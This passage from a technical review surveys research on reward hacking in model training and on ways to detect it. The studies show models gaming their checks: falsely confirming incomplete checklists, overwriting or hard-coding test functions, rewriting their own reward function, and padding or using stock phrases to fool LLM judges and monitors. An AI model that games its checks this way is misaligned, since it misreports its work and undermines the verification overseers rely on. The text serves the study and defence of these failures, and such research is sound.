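Two studies from 2024 used expert iteration, so the exploits came from the model being trained. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on a series of tasks in which only an exploit could score well. In two of the tasks, a user asks the model to confirm that a checklist is complete when it is not, and the model scores well by saying that it is. The two tasks differ only in how the checklist is presented.

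In one run, the model gave the false report on the first checklist task in about 0.2 percent of attempts. McKee-Reid and colleagues sampled until they had used up a fixed token budget, which yielded 19 successes. They then fine-tuned the model on those successes for five epochs. The exploit rate on the second checklist task, which the model had not yet trained on, rose from 1.07 percent to 84.66 percent.

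This is the closest published case to the unsolved prompts in the running example. The model found a rare exploit by itself, nothing else passed, and training on a handful of samples made the exploit its usual answer without any reinforcement learning. But this happened in only one run. The other two runs of the standard method stopped before this point because they produced fewer than ten successes.

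McKee-Reid and colleagues also tried a sampling method that finds more exploits. The model gets up to five attempts in one conversation, sees its score after each and reflects on how to improve. On the second checklist task, the original GPT-4o mini never produced the exploit in more than 10,000 separate attempts, but with reflection it did so in 2 percent of conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the successful attempts and tested it without reflection. In two of three runs, the trained model occasionally rewrote its own reward function in a task it had never trained on. This never happened with ordinary sampling. The numbers are small, and the researchers caution against drawing conclusions about production training from them.

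An exploit's rarity normally helps keep it out of the training set, but reflection can bring it in. When a developer gives the model feedback and more attempts, usually to find more honest solutions, the model can produce an exploit that would never have appeared in independent samples.

In the other study, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with 15 rounds of expert iteration. In each round, they kept the best of five answers to each of 400 multiple-choice prompts from four datasets, all of which rewarded an exploit such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Exploits became 2.6 times as frequent on four other datasets. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point, on a task where an email assistant can hide a complaint about itself, to 19 points, on a task where the model can choose code that just returns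 the expected test results. The model also reasoned more often about how its answers would be evaluated.

In both studies the reward favoured exploits throughout training, whereas real training sets consist mostly of honest solutions. More recent reinforcement learning experiments are closer to real conditions in this respect. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which Qwen3 models could either solve LeetCode programming problems or exploit a flaw in the tests, and measured how many steps passed before at least half of the answers were exploits. Runs with a higher exploit rate at the start did not always reach this point sooner, so the share of exploits is an imperfect guide to the risk. Drawing more samples per prompt could make runs reach it sooner, probably because rare exploits were then more likely to turn up.

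Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that estimates how rewarding an exploit on one prompt changes the model's behaviour on others. The prompt with the largest estimated effect asks how many ways a grid can be coloured. In a sample answer, the model returned fixed numbers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. At first, such hard-coding was much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the example tests, but the hard-coding took over, probably because it works wherever the model can see the tests.

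### Spread to other exploits

The Countdown-Code models also exploited tests in ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of them on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, and showed them up to three of the tests for each problem. A judge model then checked the solutions that passed the visible tests for exploits. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of exploits rose from 4 percent before any training to 41 percent after both stages. It rose from 3 to 38 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reached 17 percent in Qwen3-8B. On the harder LeetCode problems, the share after both stages was between 10 and 14 percent.

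Training had taught the models to overwrite the test function, but on HumanEval they mostly hard-coded the answers to the visible tests instead. Khalifa and colleagues infer from this that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit tests. The judge's decisions agreed only moderately to substantially with human annotators' decisions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increases are large.

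Work on newer models suggests this kind of spread depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier. After being fine-tuned on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models used the others more often whether or not the prompt asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on a dataset made up mostly of deliberately chosen exploits on harmless tasks and found that this led to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* similarly describes a spread from low-harm exploits to ones that involve serious harm and evading oversight. These results show how far exploitative behaviour can spread under concentrated training, but exploits are usually a small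 minority of a filtered set, and the results provide little evidence about the effect of a 1 percent share.

### Training on honest answers that considered an exploit

Removing every exploit worked in Countdown-Code but does not always work. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. They sampled solutions with a prompt that encouraged the model to pass the tests by any means, and 28 percent of the solutions were exploits. They discarded all the exploits, then fine-tuned the model on the honest solutions without the encouraging prompt. The trained model exploited the tests more often than the original, and nearly as often as a model trained in the ordinary way on only exploits.

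The reasoning in the honest answers could explain this. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. In some, the model considered adding a special case for the faulty test but decided against it. Fine-tuning reinforced those thoughts along with the honest code, but without the prompt that had encouraged them.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that fine-tuning on honest answers reduced exploits when sampling and training used the same prompt, as one would expect. Encouraging misbehaviour during sampling and dropping the encouragement for training strongly induces it, while changing the prompts in the opposite direction reduces it. An ordinary pipeline that keeps its prompt unchanged should avoid this particular problem, but checking only the final answer would not detect it.

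## Stricter verifiers and checks on the reasoning process

The most direct response to an exploit is to make the verifier accept fewer wrong outputs. Developers can test outputs on more inputs, stop the model from tampering with the tests, have a second model review outputs that pass, or examine the steps that led to the answer. These measures guard against different flaws, so a check that stops one exploit may have no effect on another.

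### What each check inspects

| Check | How it works | What it can stop | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tests, or tests hidden from the model | Runs the program on further inputs | Programs that fail on unusual inputs or hard-code the visible answers | A program that overwrites the test function |
| Read-only test harness | Keeps the software that runs the tests where the model cannot edit it | Overwriting the test function | Hard-coded answers to visible tests |
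| Second judge | A language model reviews each output that passed the first check | Empty or plainly evasive solutions | Text that misleads both checks |
| Process reward model | A model trained for the purpose scores each step of the reasoning | Correct answers reached through bad steps | Padding, and steps that only look sound |
| Action gate | A program compares each of an agent's actions with written rules or a reference | Forbidden payments, deletions and messages | Anything the rules leave out |

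In the running example, adding more tests would not stop the exploit, because it replaces the function that runs them. Moving that function out of the model's reach would stop it. *Checking the Checkers* describes a similar effort. After researchers hardened the scripts that grade tool-using agents, exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the agents completed as many tasks as before.

### More tests per problem

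*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measures how better tests affect training. The study was preregistered, so its main hypotheses and success criteria were set before the data were collected. It uses MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about 3 tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 generated tests for each of the same problems. The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 250 problems. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five otherwise identical runs used the MBPP+ tests.

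The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but on problems outside the training set, the models trained on the extra tests were only 0.20 points better. The study puts an upper limit of 0.75 points on that difference. The false positives inflated the training score but had little effect on what the models could do. Their share of rewarded answers barely changed, from 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 percent in the last.

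This is reassuring about ordinary gaps in test suites, but less so about exploits, because each error was specific to one problem and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had no single trick to reuse. GRPO also keeps some of the probability weighting that fine-tuning lacks.

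GRPO samples answers in groups, here eight per problem. In 12 to 14 percent of the groups with at least one passing answer, depending on the model, every passing answer was a false positive. These groups are a real counterpart to the unsolved prompts in the running example. For such a problem, a developer who fine-tuned on the accepted answers would train only on programs that the extra tests reject.

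The false positives were concentrated in a few problems, which makes them easier to fix. Before training, the study sampled 16 answers per problem and calculated how many of the answers that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This score predicted where false positives would later earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

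The extra tests also had errors. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded false positives in the main experiment confirmed that about 48 percent were incorrect programs. Most of the others failed for reasons such as an invalid test input, a time limit or a test that rejected correct code.

### Scoring the reasoning steps

Testing only the final answer cannot detect bad reasoning behind a correct one. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated how common this is by having Claude examine the reasoning in about 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude found flaws in 26.28 percent of the samples whose final answer was correct. In one training example, a puzzle about finding a counterfeit coin, the model gave the right number of weighings, but its first weighing compared coins totalling 3 grams with coins totalling 8.

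The Process Consistency Filter (PROF) samples more answers than it needs and sorts them by whether the final result is correct. A process reward model then scores each step. PROF averages the step scores for each answer, penalizes answers with only one step or too many steps, and keeps the correct answers that score best. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed 65.88 percent of those with flawed reasoning.

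That figure is less impressive than it seems, because dropping half of the answers at random would have removed 50 percent of the flawed ones. PROF also discarded about 44 percent of the answers with sound reasoning. Flawed answers still made up about 18 percent of what remained, compared with 26 percent before.

Even so, this modest improvement in the data helped. When Ye and colleagues tested PROF with a variant of RAFT, drawing eight samples per prompt and keeping up to four, the average benchmark score was 39.3, compared with 37.8 for eight samples without the process filter.

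Most of the flawed answers were probably careless or lucky. PROF is weak against exploits on hard prompts because it ranks a prompt's correct answers only against one another, with no minimum score. The version for GRPO also tries to keep equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. If only one answer to a prompt passes the final check, PROF keeps it, however poor its reasoning. On an otherwise unsolved prompt, that answer would be the exploit. A fixed minimum score could reject it, but only if the process reward model gave the exploit a low score.

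### Gates on an agent's actions

A program can inspect an agent's actions one at a time. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this with a verifier for agents that operate a simulated phone. Human annotators wrote down the actions each task requires, and the verifier compares every action that changes something with this reference, ignoring actions that only read information. Details such as identifiers must match exactly, while a language model judges free text. The verifier also checks the order and timing of the actions.

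On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99 percent of the runs this verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53 percent of those accepted by a language model judging alone. The verifier rejected 5 percent of the correct runs. This accuracy requires people to write a reference for every task.

A gate based on general rules needs no reference for each task. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, tested one as a filter for fine-tuning. The agent, Qwen3-8B, worked on simulated banking, travel and office tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text planted in an agent's data can hijack the agent. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each type of task, and software turned it into rules. The gate tracks where information came from. For example, it blocks a payment if the user never named the recipient and the account records don't show them.

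Yu first fine-tuned the agent on its own successful runs, with and without the gate as an extra filter. Yu then trained the gate-filtered model further with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of runs and makes the better run in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The versions of this second stage differed in which runs served as the worse ones.

| Training | Test runs with a forbidden action |
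|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Fine-tuning on all successful runs | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successful runs that the gate accepted | 28.8% |
| Then preference training against failures with no forbidden action | 31.9% |
| Then preference training against any failures | 20.2% |
| Then preference training against runs that the gate refused | 10.3% |

As a filter, the gate reduced forbidden actions by only 2 percentage points, which is no more than the variation between training runs. It had little to remove, since only 71 of 570 successful training runs contained an action it would block. In 26 of those 71, it wrongly blocked something the user had asked for.

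The same gate was far more useful when training used its refusals as negative examples. Filtered-sample training discards rejected runs, so catching a forbidden action does not directly teach the model to avoid it. Likewise, if a stricter verifier catches every exploit on an unsolved prompt, that prompt contributes no training data, and the model can produce the exploit again in the next round.

However, preference training partly taught the agent to avoid the guarded tools even when their use was legitimate, and in one run its success rate on travel tasks fell from 33.3 to 16.7 percent.

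### How models exploit stricter checks

Process reward models and judges are verifiers too, and a model can learn what they wrongly accept. Ye and colleagues compared PROF with the common practice of adding process scores to the reward. Adding the scores lowered average accuracy from 49.9 to 47.3 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 23.6 to 15.7 percent for a smaller Llama model. The Qwen model had learned to write long, repetitive steps that raised its average process score. PROF avoided this problem, and Ye and colleagues attribute its success to using the scores to select answers instead of adding them to the reward.

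*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied such failures in a setting where a program can calculate exactly how good an explanation is. A model must explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and a good explanation cites only the features that decided the outcome. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models against this exact verifier and seven kinds of deliberately degraded verifier.

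| What the verifier rewarded | Verifier's own final score | True final score |
|---|---|---|
| Citing the right features and no others | same as the true score | 0.871 |
| Citing enough features to determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Citing the relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Stating the correct decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The true score was 0.731 before training, so all three degraded verifiers in the table left the model slightly worse. The verifiers in the second and third rows can't detect padding, and the model learned to cite nearly everything. One explanation from late in training listed eight features when three would have been enough. This padding works on every prompt, so a filter that kept high-scoring explanations would also keep it. The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently, providing no signal in 137 of 150 training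 steps because the model nearly always got the decision right.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that verifiers that scored explanations too generously did more damage than ones that scored them too harshly with the same rate of ranking errors. A second implementation reproduced this pattern, but not the size of the damage. The loss from the verifier in the second row averaged 0.218 in the original experiment and ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in ten later runs. A language model used as a verifier caused no measurable harm when it ranked explanations much as the exact verifier did, though the researchers trained against only one such judge.

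*Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a judge tended to approve answers that began with certain stock phrases, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they make many of the same mistakes. By one estimate in the survey, nine leading models together are equivalent to about two independent votes.

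Some tasks have no single right answer, so the judge grades responses against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and counted how many all three rejected.

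With the weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Before training, the weak judge had wrongly credited 10.3 percent of all criteria and the strong judge 4.8 percent, so testing them on a fixed set of answers understated how much their performance would differ in training.

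Even the strong judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. After the model was trained with this judge on medical questions, the panel preferred it to the original model on 85.8 percent of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent without them. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, and the trained model's responses had become more complete but longer and less accurate. A second judge using the same rubrics would have approved of them too.

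Developers can repair a judge once they know which tricks work on it, but the repair may not last. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge that researchers trained to reject known tricks. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42. A new search then found other strings that the repaired judges accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time.

### Genuine solutions that strict checks reject

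Stricter checks also reject correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used programs that compare mathematical answers by fixed rules. More than 99 percent of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but the programs rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, often because of a difference in format. For example, a program may not recognize "3 hours" as equal to "180 minutes". The programs rejected a larger share of correct answers from more capable models, which solve questions with more complicated answers.

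Huang and colleagues had a small language model reconsider each rejection to recover some of these answers. This raised average benchmark accuracy after training by 2.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning such models for verification made them more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but also made some easier to exploit during training.

If a stricter check rejected 14 percent of correct programs, spread evenly across problems, and no exploits, the share of exploits in the running example would rise only from 0.22 to 0.26 percent. But the losses are often uneven. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one verifier rejected 49 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. Suppose a correct solution and an exploit each appear once in 1,000 attempts at a hard prompt. If the check rejects half of the correct solutions but none of the exploits,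 exploits rise from half of the accepted answers to two thirds.

The worst case is a test that no correct solution can pass. According to the same survey, tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective 61.9 percent of the time and rejected even the reference solution. A program that overwrites the test function would still pass such a test. If such tests affected 100 of the 900 solvable prompts in the running example, they would double the number of prompts on which only the exploit can succeed. Developers can catch this error by running every new test against a solution known to be correct.

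### A tenfold stricter check in the running example

Suppose a better verifier accepts only a tenth of the exploits the old one did, and still accepts every correct program. With 64 samples per prompt, the share of exploits in the retained set falls from 0.22 to 0.02 percent. This is a real gain, especially since most unsolved prompts would then add nothing to that set.

The gain depends on the limit of 64 attempts. Suppose the developer removes the limit and samples each prompt until it has four successes. The retained set then has 4,000 programs, including 400 from the 100 unsolved prompts, all of them exploits. The solvable prompts add about 7 more exploits with the old verifier and about 1 with the new one. The stricter verifier therefore lowers the share of exploits only from 10.2 to 10.0 percent. Its main effect is to raise the number of attempts each unsolved prompt takes from about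 4,000 to about 40,000.

The share of accepted outputs that are false positives, (1 − α)ε/ρ, hardly changes under a stricter verifier because, on an unsolved prompt, the true success rate α is zero and the acceptance rate ρ equals ε, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong output. Every accepted output is therefore a false positive, whether ε is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. A stricter verifier makes it less likely that an exploit gets through in a given number of attempts, but any that do still make up the whole retained set for that prompt.

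The growth times for a prompt where only the exploit can pass show the same thing. Suppose the verifier blocks nine tenths of the ways the model writes the exploit, so the forms that still pass start at one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. Those forms then need 10 times as long to take over under plain policy gradient, but under fine-tuning on successes the time increases only from about 7 units to 9.

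Fine-tuning would favour the forms of exploit that the stricter verifier cannot detect, because only those reach the retained set. A verifier that blocked 90 percent of the original model's exploits could therefore block a much smaller share of the next model's. The developer measured the tenfold improvement on the original model's outputs, so it may not last beyond the first round.

A stricter verifier therefore lowers the false-positive rate but does not restore probability weighting.

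### Closing a loophole completely

The exception is a check that makes an exploit impossible. If ε is exactly zero, no number of attempts at an unsolved prompt will produce a success, so the developer has to abandon the prompt or set it aside, and fine-tuning has no exploit to amplify. The weighting is still missing, but it no longer matters for this exploit. The Countdown-Code run without exploits in its fine-tuning data shows how well this can work.

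Even if a stricter verifier reduces the acceptance rate for an exploit from one in 1,000 to one in a million, a developer who samples for long enough will still find the exploit. Some checks can reduce the rate to zero by design. If the model's program cannot change the test function or the reported result, overwriting the test cannot work, however the model writes the attempt. A judge that looks for signs of tampering could still miss an attempt.

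Closing one loophole also leaves the others open. A model that can't access the test function could still hard-code the answers to any tests it can see, and fine-tuning would fully reinforce that exploit. Removing exploits from the training data also does not always remove the tendency to cheat, as in the experiment where GPT-4o mini cheated more after training only on honest solutions.

Testing alone cannot establish that a loophole is closed. If 30,000 independent attempts at tampering all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. In the running example, tampering succeeds at that rate against the stricter verifier, and exploits still made up a tenth of the retained set when sampling had no limit.

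## Auditing the samples that were kept

An audit reviews the retained set after the verifier has run and before fine-tuning starts. The auditor can be a person, a judge model or a probe (a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations instead of its text). A stricter verifier applies the same rule to every sample and sends whatever passes straight into training. An auditor can instead read a small selection closely, compare samples with one another, and respond to an exploit by deleting the sample, repairing the verifier or dropping the prompt. A judge model that reads every accepted sample and automatically deletes the ones it rejects is a second verifier rather than an auditor.

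The retained set is a fixed file, so an audit doesn't need to be fast. Khalifa and colleagues point out that removing the exploits from the training data in Countdown-Code required access to the true reward, but only once and offline.

### Why the training log is not enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers cannot, in general, avoid the laborious work of reading samples by looking for exploits in data that training produces anyway. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns reward by passing an automatic check. The proof covers a complete log of the prompts, the outputs and the verifier's decisions, together with the model's probabilities and gradients.

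A detector that uses only the training log cannot tell whether the verifier accepted only correct outputs or also accepted some exploits. If the verifier accepts the same outputs in both cases, the model gets the same rewards and updates, so the logs are identical. The detector must therefore raise an alarm in both cases or in neither.

The proof assumes that the developer knows nothing about the task beyond the verifier's decisions. That assumption no longer holds if the developer reads a sample and sees the program redefine the function that tests it. The developer can still use the log to help choose which samples to read.

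### The size of a random audit

In the running example with 64 samples per prompt, the 64 exploits make up 0.22 percent of the retained set. If an auditor reads n programs chosen at random and recognizes every exploit, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0022)^n.

| Programs read | Chance of finding an exploit | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 500 | 67% | 1.1 |
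| 1,350 | 95% | 3.0 |
| 2,075 | 99% | 4.6 |

An audit of 500 programs misses the exploit completely one time in three. A clean result is weak evidence because, at the 95 percent confidence level, it is compatible with an exploit share of up to 0.6 percent, almost three times the actual share.

Deleting only the exploits the audit finds would remove about one in 64. Finding one is useful mainly because it shows the developer how the exploit works. After seeing a program overwrite the test function, the developer can locate the other 63 with a text search for that function's name and move the function out of the model's reach. This works for an exploit that looks much the same every time, but it would not have worked on the MBPP problem where all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

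### Audits aimed at low acceptance rates

A random audit also checks few programs from unsolved prompts, where exploits can do the most damage. Only about 6 of the 64 exploits come from these prompts, and a random selection of 500 programs has about a 10 percent chance of including any of those 6.

Exploits are easy to find from the number of successes on each prompt. A solvable prompt yields about 32 successes in 64 attempts and practically never as few as two. An unsolved prompt that yields any successes nearly always yields only one or two. An auditor who reads only the accepted samples from prompts with one or two successes therefore has about six programs to read, all of them exploits.

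This leaves about 58 exploits on the solvable prompts. They matter less, because correct programs for the same prompts compete with them.

Real training sets also contain hard prompts that the model occasionally solves without an exploit. Suppose the developer adds 100 prompts on which one attempt in 100 is correct and one in 1,000 is the exploit. About 47 of them will have one or two successes, and the auditor's list will grow to about 66 programs. About 12 of those, or 18 percent, are exploits, compared with 0.24 percent of the whole retained set. Exploits make up a larger share of the list because accepted outputs are more likely to be false positives on prompts with low acceptance rates.

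The developer has to record the acceptance rate during sampling, because the training file may not show it. If the pipeline keeps one success per prompt, an unsolved prompt looks the same in the file as a solvable one. If it samples each prompt until one success appears, the developer can tell them apart by the number of attempts. A solvable prompt takes about 2 attempts and an unsolved one about 1,000, so the 100 prompts with the most attempts would be almost exactly the 100 unsolved ones.

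The method also works best in the first round. If the auditor misses an exploit and fine-tuning makes the model use it in every sample for that prompt, the prompt will have a perfect acceptance rate in the second round, and an audit of low acceptance rates would skip it. Comparing rounds would help, since a jump from one success in 64 to 64 in 64 means the model has either improved remarkably on that prompt or learned to cheat.

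This kind of audit uses the exploit's rarity, which fine-tuning ignores, but only to choose which samples to read. It therefore lowers the number of exploits without restoring probability weighting.

### Reviewers that make mistakes

These calculations assume that the auditor recognizes every exploit. Suppose instead that a judge model reads the whole retained set and classifies 90 percent of the correct programs and 90 percent of the exploits correctly. It flags about 58 exploits and 2,880 correct programs, so only 2 percent of its flags are right. Deleting everything it flags lowers the share of exploits to 0.02 percent but also removes a tenth of the correct programs. With 70 percent accuracy, the share falls to 0.1 percent and 30 percent of the correct programs are lost.

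These figures come from one pass over a fixed file. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, tested how monitors of varying accuracy perform over a whole reinforcement learning run. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, and a flaw in the environment let the model's program replace that function with its own. They counted an answer as an exploit if it failed the real tests but passed its own run_tests().

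Before training, the model exploited the flaw, or tried to, in only 0.09 percent of its answers. Each training step covered 256 answers, so an attempt would have appeared about once every four steps. The exploit still became dominant in every run without a safeguard, usually within 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model used it in 79 percent of test answers, and in another 14 percent it solved the problem but replaced the function anyway. The test prompts used other function names, so the model had not just memorized one name.

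Wong and colleagues compared two ways of acting on a monitor's flags. Screening removes flagged answers from the update, much as an auditor deletes samples from a training file. A penalty keeps the flagged answers but subtracts from their reward an amount equal to the reward for correct code. They ran each combination of monitor and method three times.

With an exact monitor, screening out exploits and penalizing them both kept exploits rare, and the models solved more problems than a model trained without the flaw. The penalty kept the exploit rate near zero, but exploits slowly returned under screening and reached 0.9 percent, even though none contributed to an update. Correct programs that also replaced the test function did not count as exploits, so they stayed in training and became more common. Wong and colleagues think this habit indirectly encouraged the exploit. An auditor should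 therefore treat replacing the test function as a defect even when the program is correct.

Wong and colleagues also simulated less accurate monitors by flipping enough of the exact monitor's labels to reduce its accuracy to 90 or 70 percent. Penalties still prevented exploits better than screening, but they also did more damage to the model's programming ability. When a monitor wrongly flags an honest answer, screening only discards it, whereas a penalty can teach the model to avoid honest code.

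Penalties can also be too small. In one run where exploits were detected with 90 percent accuracy, correct code earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. A flagged exploit kept 0.5 points and an unflagged one earned 3.5, so the average exploit earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points. This was still more than the 0.5 points for an honest wrong answer. Wong and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 4 points would have brought the average down to −0.1.

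Two monitors that a developer could build worked more reliably for penalties than for screening. Penalties based on a probe with about 80 percent accuracy during training kept exploits at zero, but one of three runs that used the probe for screening failed. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, was right only about half the time during training, though it caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of exploits. Penalties based on its judgments still gave protection, but two of three screening runs failed.

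Deleting samples can backfire, as it did in one of those failures. The model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge made many mistakes. The judge began to remove nearly every sample, and the few exploits that got through then made up almost all of the remaining data.

A model cannot adapt to an audit of a fixed file during the audit, but it can adapt between rounds, as it can to a stricter verifier. Filtered-sample training can only screen out flagged samples. Like Yu's security gate, it therefore lacks the added protection of training against them.

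### Reading a few samples to label many

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) extend a small audit to a large retained set. For each accepted answer, they calculate the gradient that fine-tuning on it would produce for a few added weights in five layers, then compress that gradient into a short vector. An algorithm sorts the vectors into two clusters. A reviewer then reads the 16 answers nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the exploits. The labels for the whole set therefore depend on reading 32 answers. In the experiments, the reviewer was a strong language model.

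The exploits were hard to spot in the text. Each mathematics problem included the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID, and the model could copy it while writing plausible reasoning. To find out which responses relied on this hint, Wang and colleagues replaced it with a wrong answer and checked whether the model still answered correctly. They also put a similar hint in programming problems, where a language model that read the reasoning detected exploits with an F1 score of about 10 percent, compared with about 80 percent for the gradient clusters. F1 combines the share of exploits that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

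Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning and stopped before the exploit had fully taken over. They then sampled answers, kept the accepted ones, selected a subset and fine-tuned on it. One selection method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at several points and checks how early the model can give the accepted answer.

| Model | Honest accuracy, mathematics | Honest accuracy, programming |
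|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random subset | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned on a subset chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuned on a subset chosen by gradient clusters | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Trained without the hints | 48.4% | 36.5% |

On the programming problems, fine-tuning on accepted answers without a good audit made the model worse. With the gradient clusters, fine-tuning improved the model, but it still performed much worse than one that had never had the hints.

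Exploits were common in these experiments, and the method would probably do less well on rare ones. Its accuracy fell when exploits made up more than 90 percent of the answers, because the clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. With exploits at 0.2 percent, the imbalance is even greater, in the other direction. The method might work better on samples from prompts with low acceptance rates, where exploits could make up a fifth of the total.

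### Auditing the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can learn to cheat from the retained samples even after a perfect audit of their final answers. This happened when researchers sampled honest solutions from GPT-4o mini using a prompt that encouraged cheating, then fine-tuned the model on those solutions without the prompt.

Their audit was more careful than most. They sampled up to ten solutions per problem to find an honest one, and a judge model removed the exploits it detected. One of the researchers then read many of the 146 remaining solutions, searched the reasoning for words such as "test" and "incorrect", and removed two or three exploits that the judge had missed. Mislabelled exploits are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

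In a fifth of the remaining solutions, the model had noticed that one of the tests was wrong. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, but the faulty test listed a different number as the answer. The model considered adding a condition to pass that test, then wrote the correct one-line program.

The missing probability weighting offers a partial explanation. At the first step, the chance of drawing a sample offsets the factor 1/π(y) only if sampling and training use the same prompt. Here the sampling prompt made thoughts about satisfying the tests common, so the samples contained more of this reasoning than the model would have produced under the training prompt, and nothing corrected for the difference. The final answers were mostly honest under either prompt, so training had less to change in them.

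The researchers also fine-tuned other models on the same solutions with the encouraging prompt removed. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did after training on the same solutions with the prompt left in.

The obvious remedy is to delete solutions whose reasoning states an intention to pass the tests. One reader of the study gave an 80 percent chance that this would at least halve the effect that carried over between models. One of the study's researchers predicted that halving the number of solutions that mention the tests would reduce the effect by 40 percent in GPT-4o mini and by 70 percent in the other models. In both forecasts, auditing the reasoning should help but probably would not remove the whole effect.

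Auditors should also check which prompt produced each sample. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* recommends the opposite change of prompt, which kept models from learning to overwrite evaluation functions, the same kind of exploit as in the running example.

### Turning audit results into a correction

Audit findings can be used to correct the training update as well as to delete samples. Moya and colleagues developed such a correction for reinforcement learning. Let G be the probability that the model produces a correct output and H the probability that it produces an exploit the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts every correct output, the acceptance rate is G + H. Training on the verifier's reward raises this sum regardless of how it is split between G and H.

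The correction uses audited exploits to estimate the gradient of H, the direction of weight change that makes exploits more likely fastest. It removes the part of this gradient that would change the acceptance rate, G + H, and moves the model's weights in the direction opposite to what remains. To a first approximation, the acceptance rate stays the same, so any probability taken from exploits goes to correct outputs.

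The auditor can estimate the number of exploits without reading every accepted output. If each output has a one-in-four chance of being audited, counting each exploit found four times gives an estimate that is right on average. A developer could apply the same principle to an audit aimed at low acceptance rates, where some samples are much more likely to be audited than others, as long as the developer knows each sample's chance and none is zero. Very small chances give any exploits found very large weights, which makes the estimate noisy.

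Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to turn six digits into twelve by following a set of rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two digits and wrong elsewhere, so copying the hint was an exploit. At the start, 30.5 percent of the model's answers were correct and 39.1 percent were exploits.

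| Training | Correct answers | Exploits | Outputs audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0 |
| GRPO with the correction, all accepted outputs audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 293 |
| GRPO with the correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 72 |

In the experiment, 72 labels were enough to reverse the outcome, but exploits were easy to find because they made up more than half of the accepted outputs at the start. In the running example's retained set, 72 random audits would find an average of 0.16 exploits, so the correction would usually have none to use. The experiment's labels were also all correct, whereas an auditor would sometimes make mistakes.

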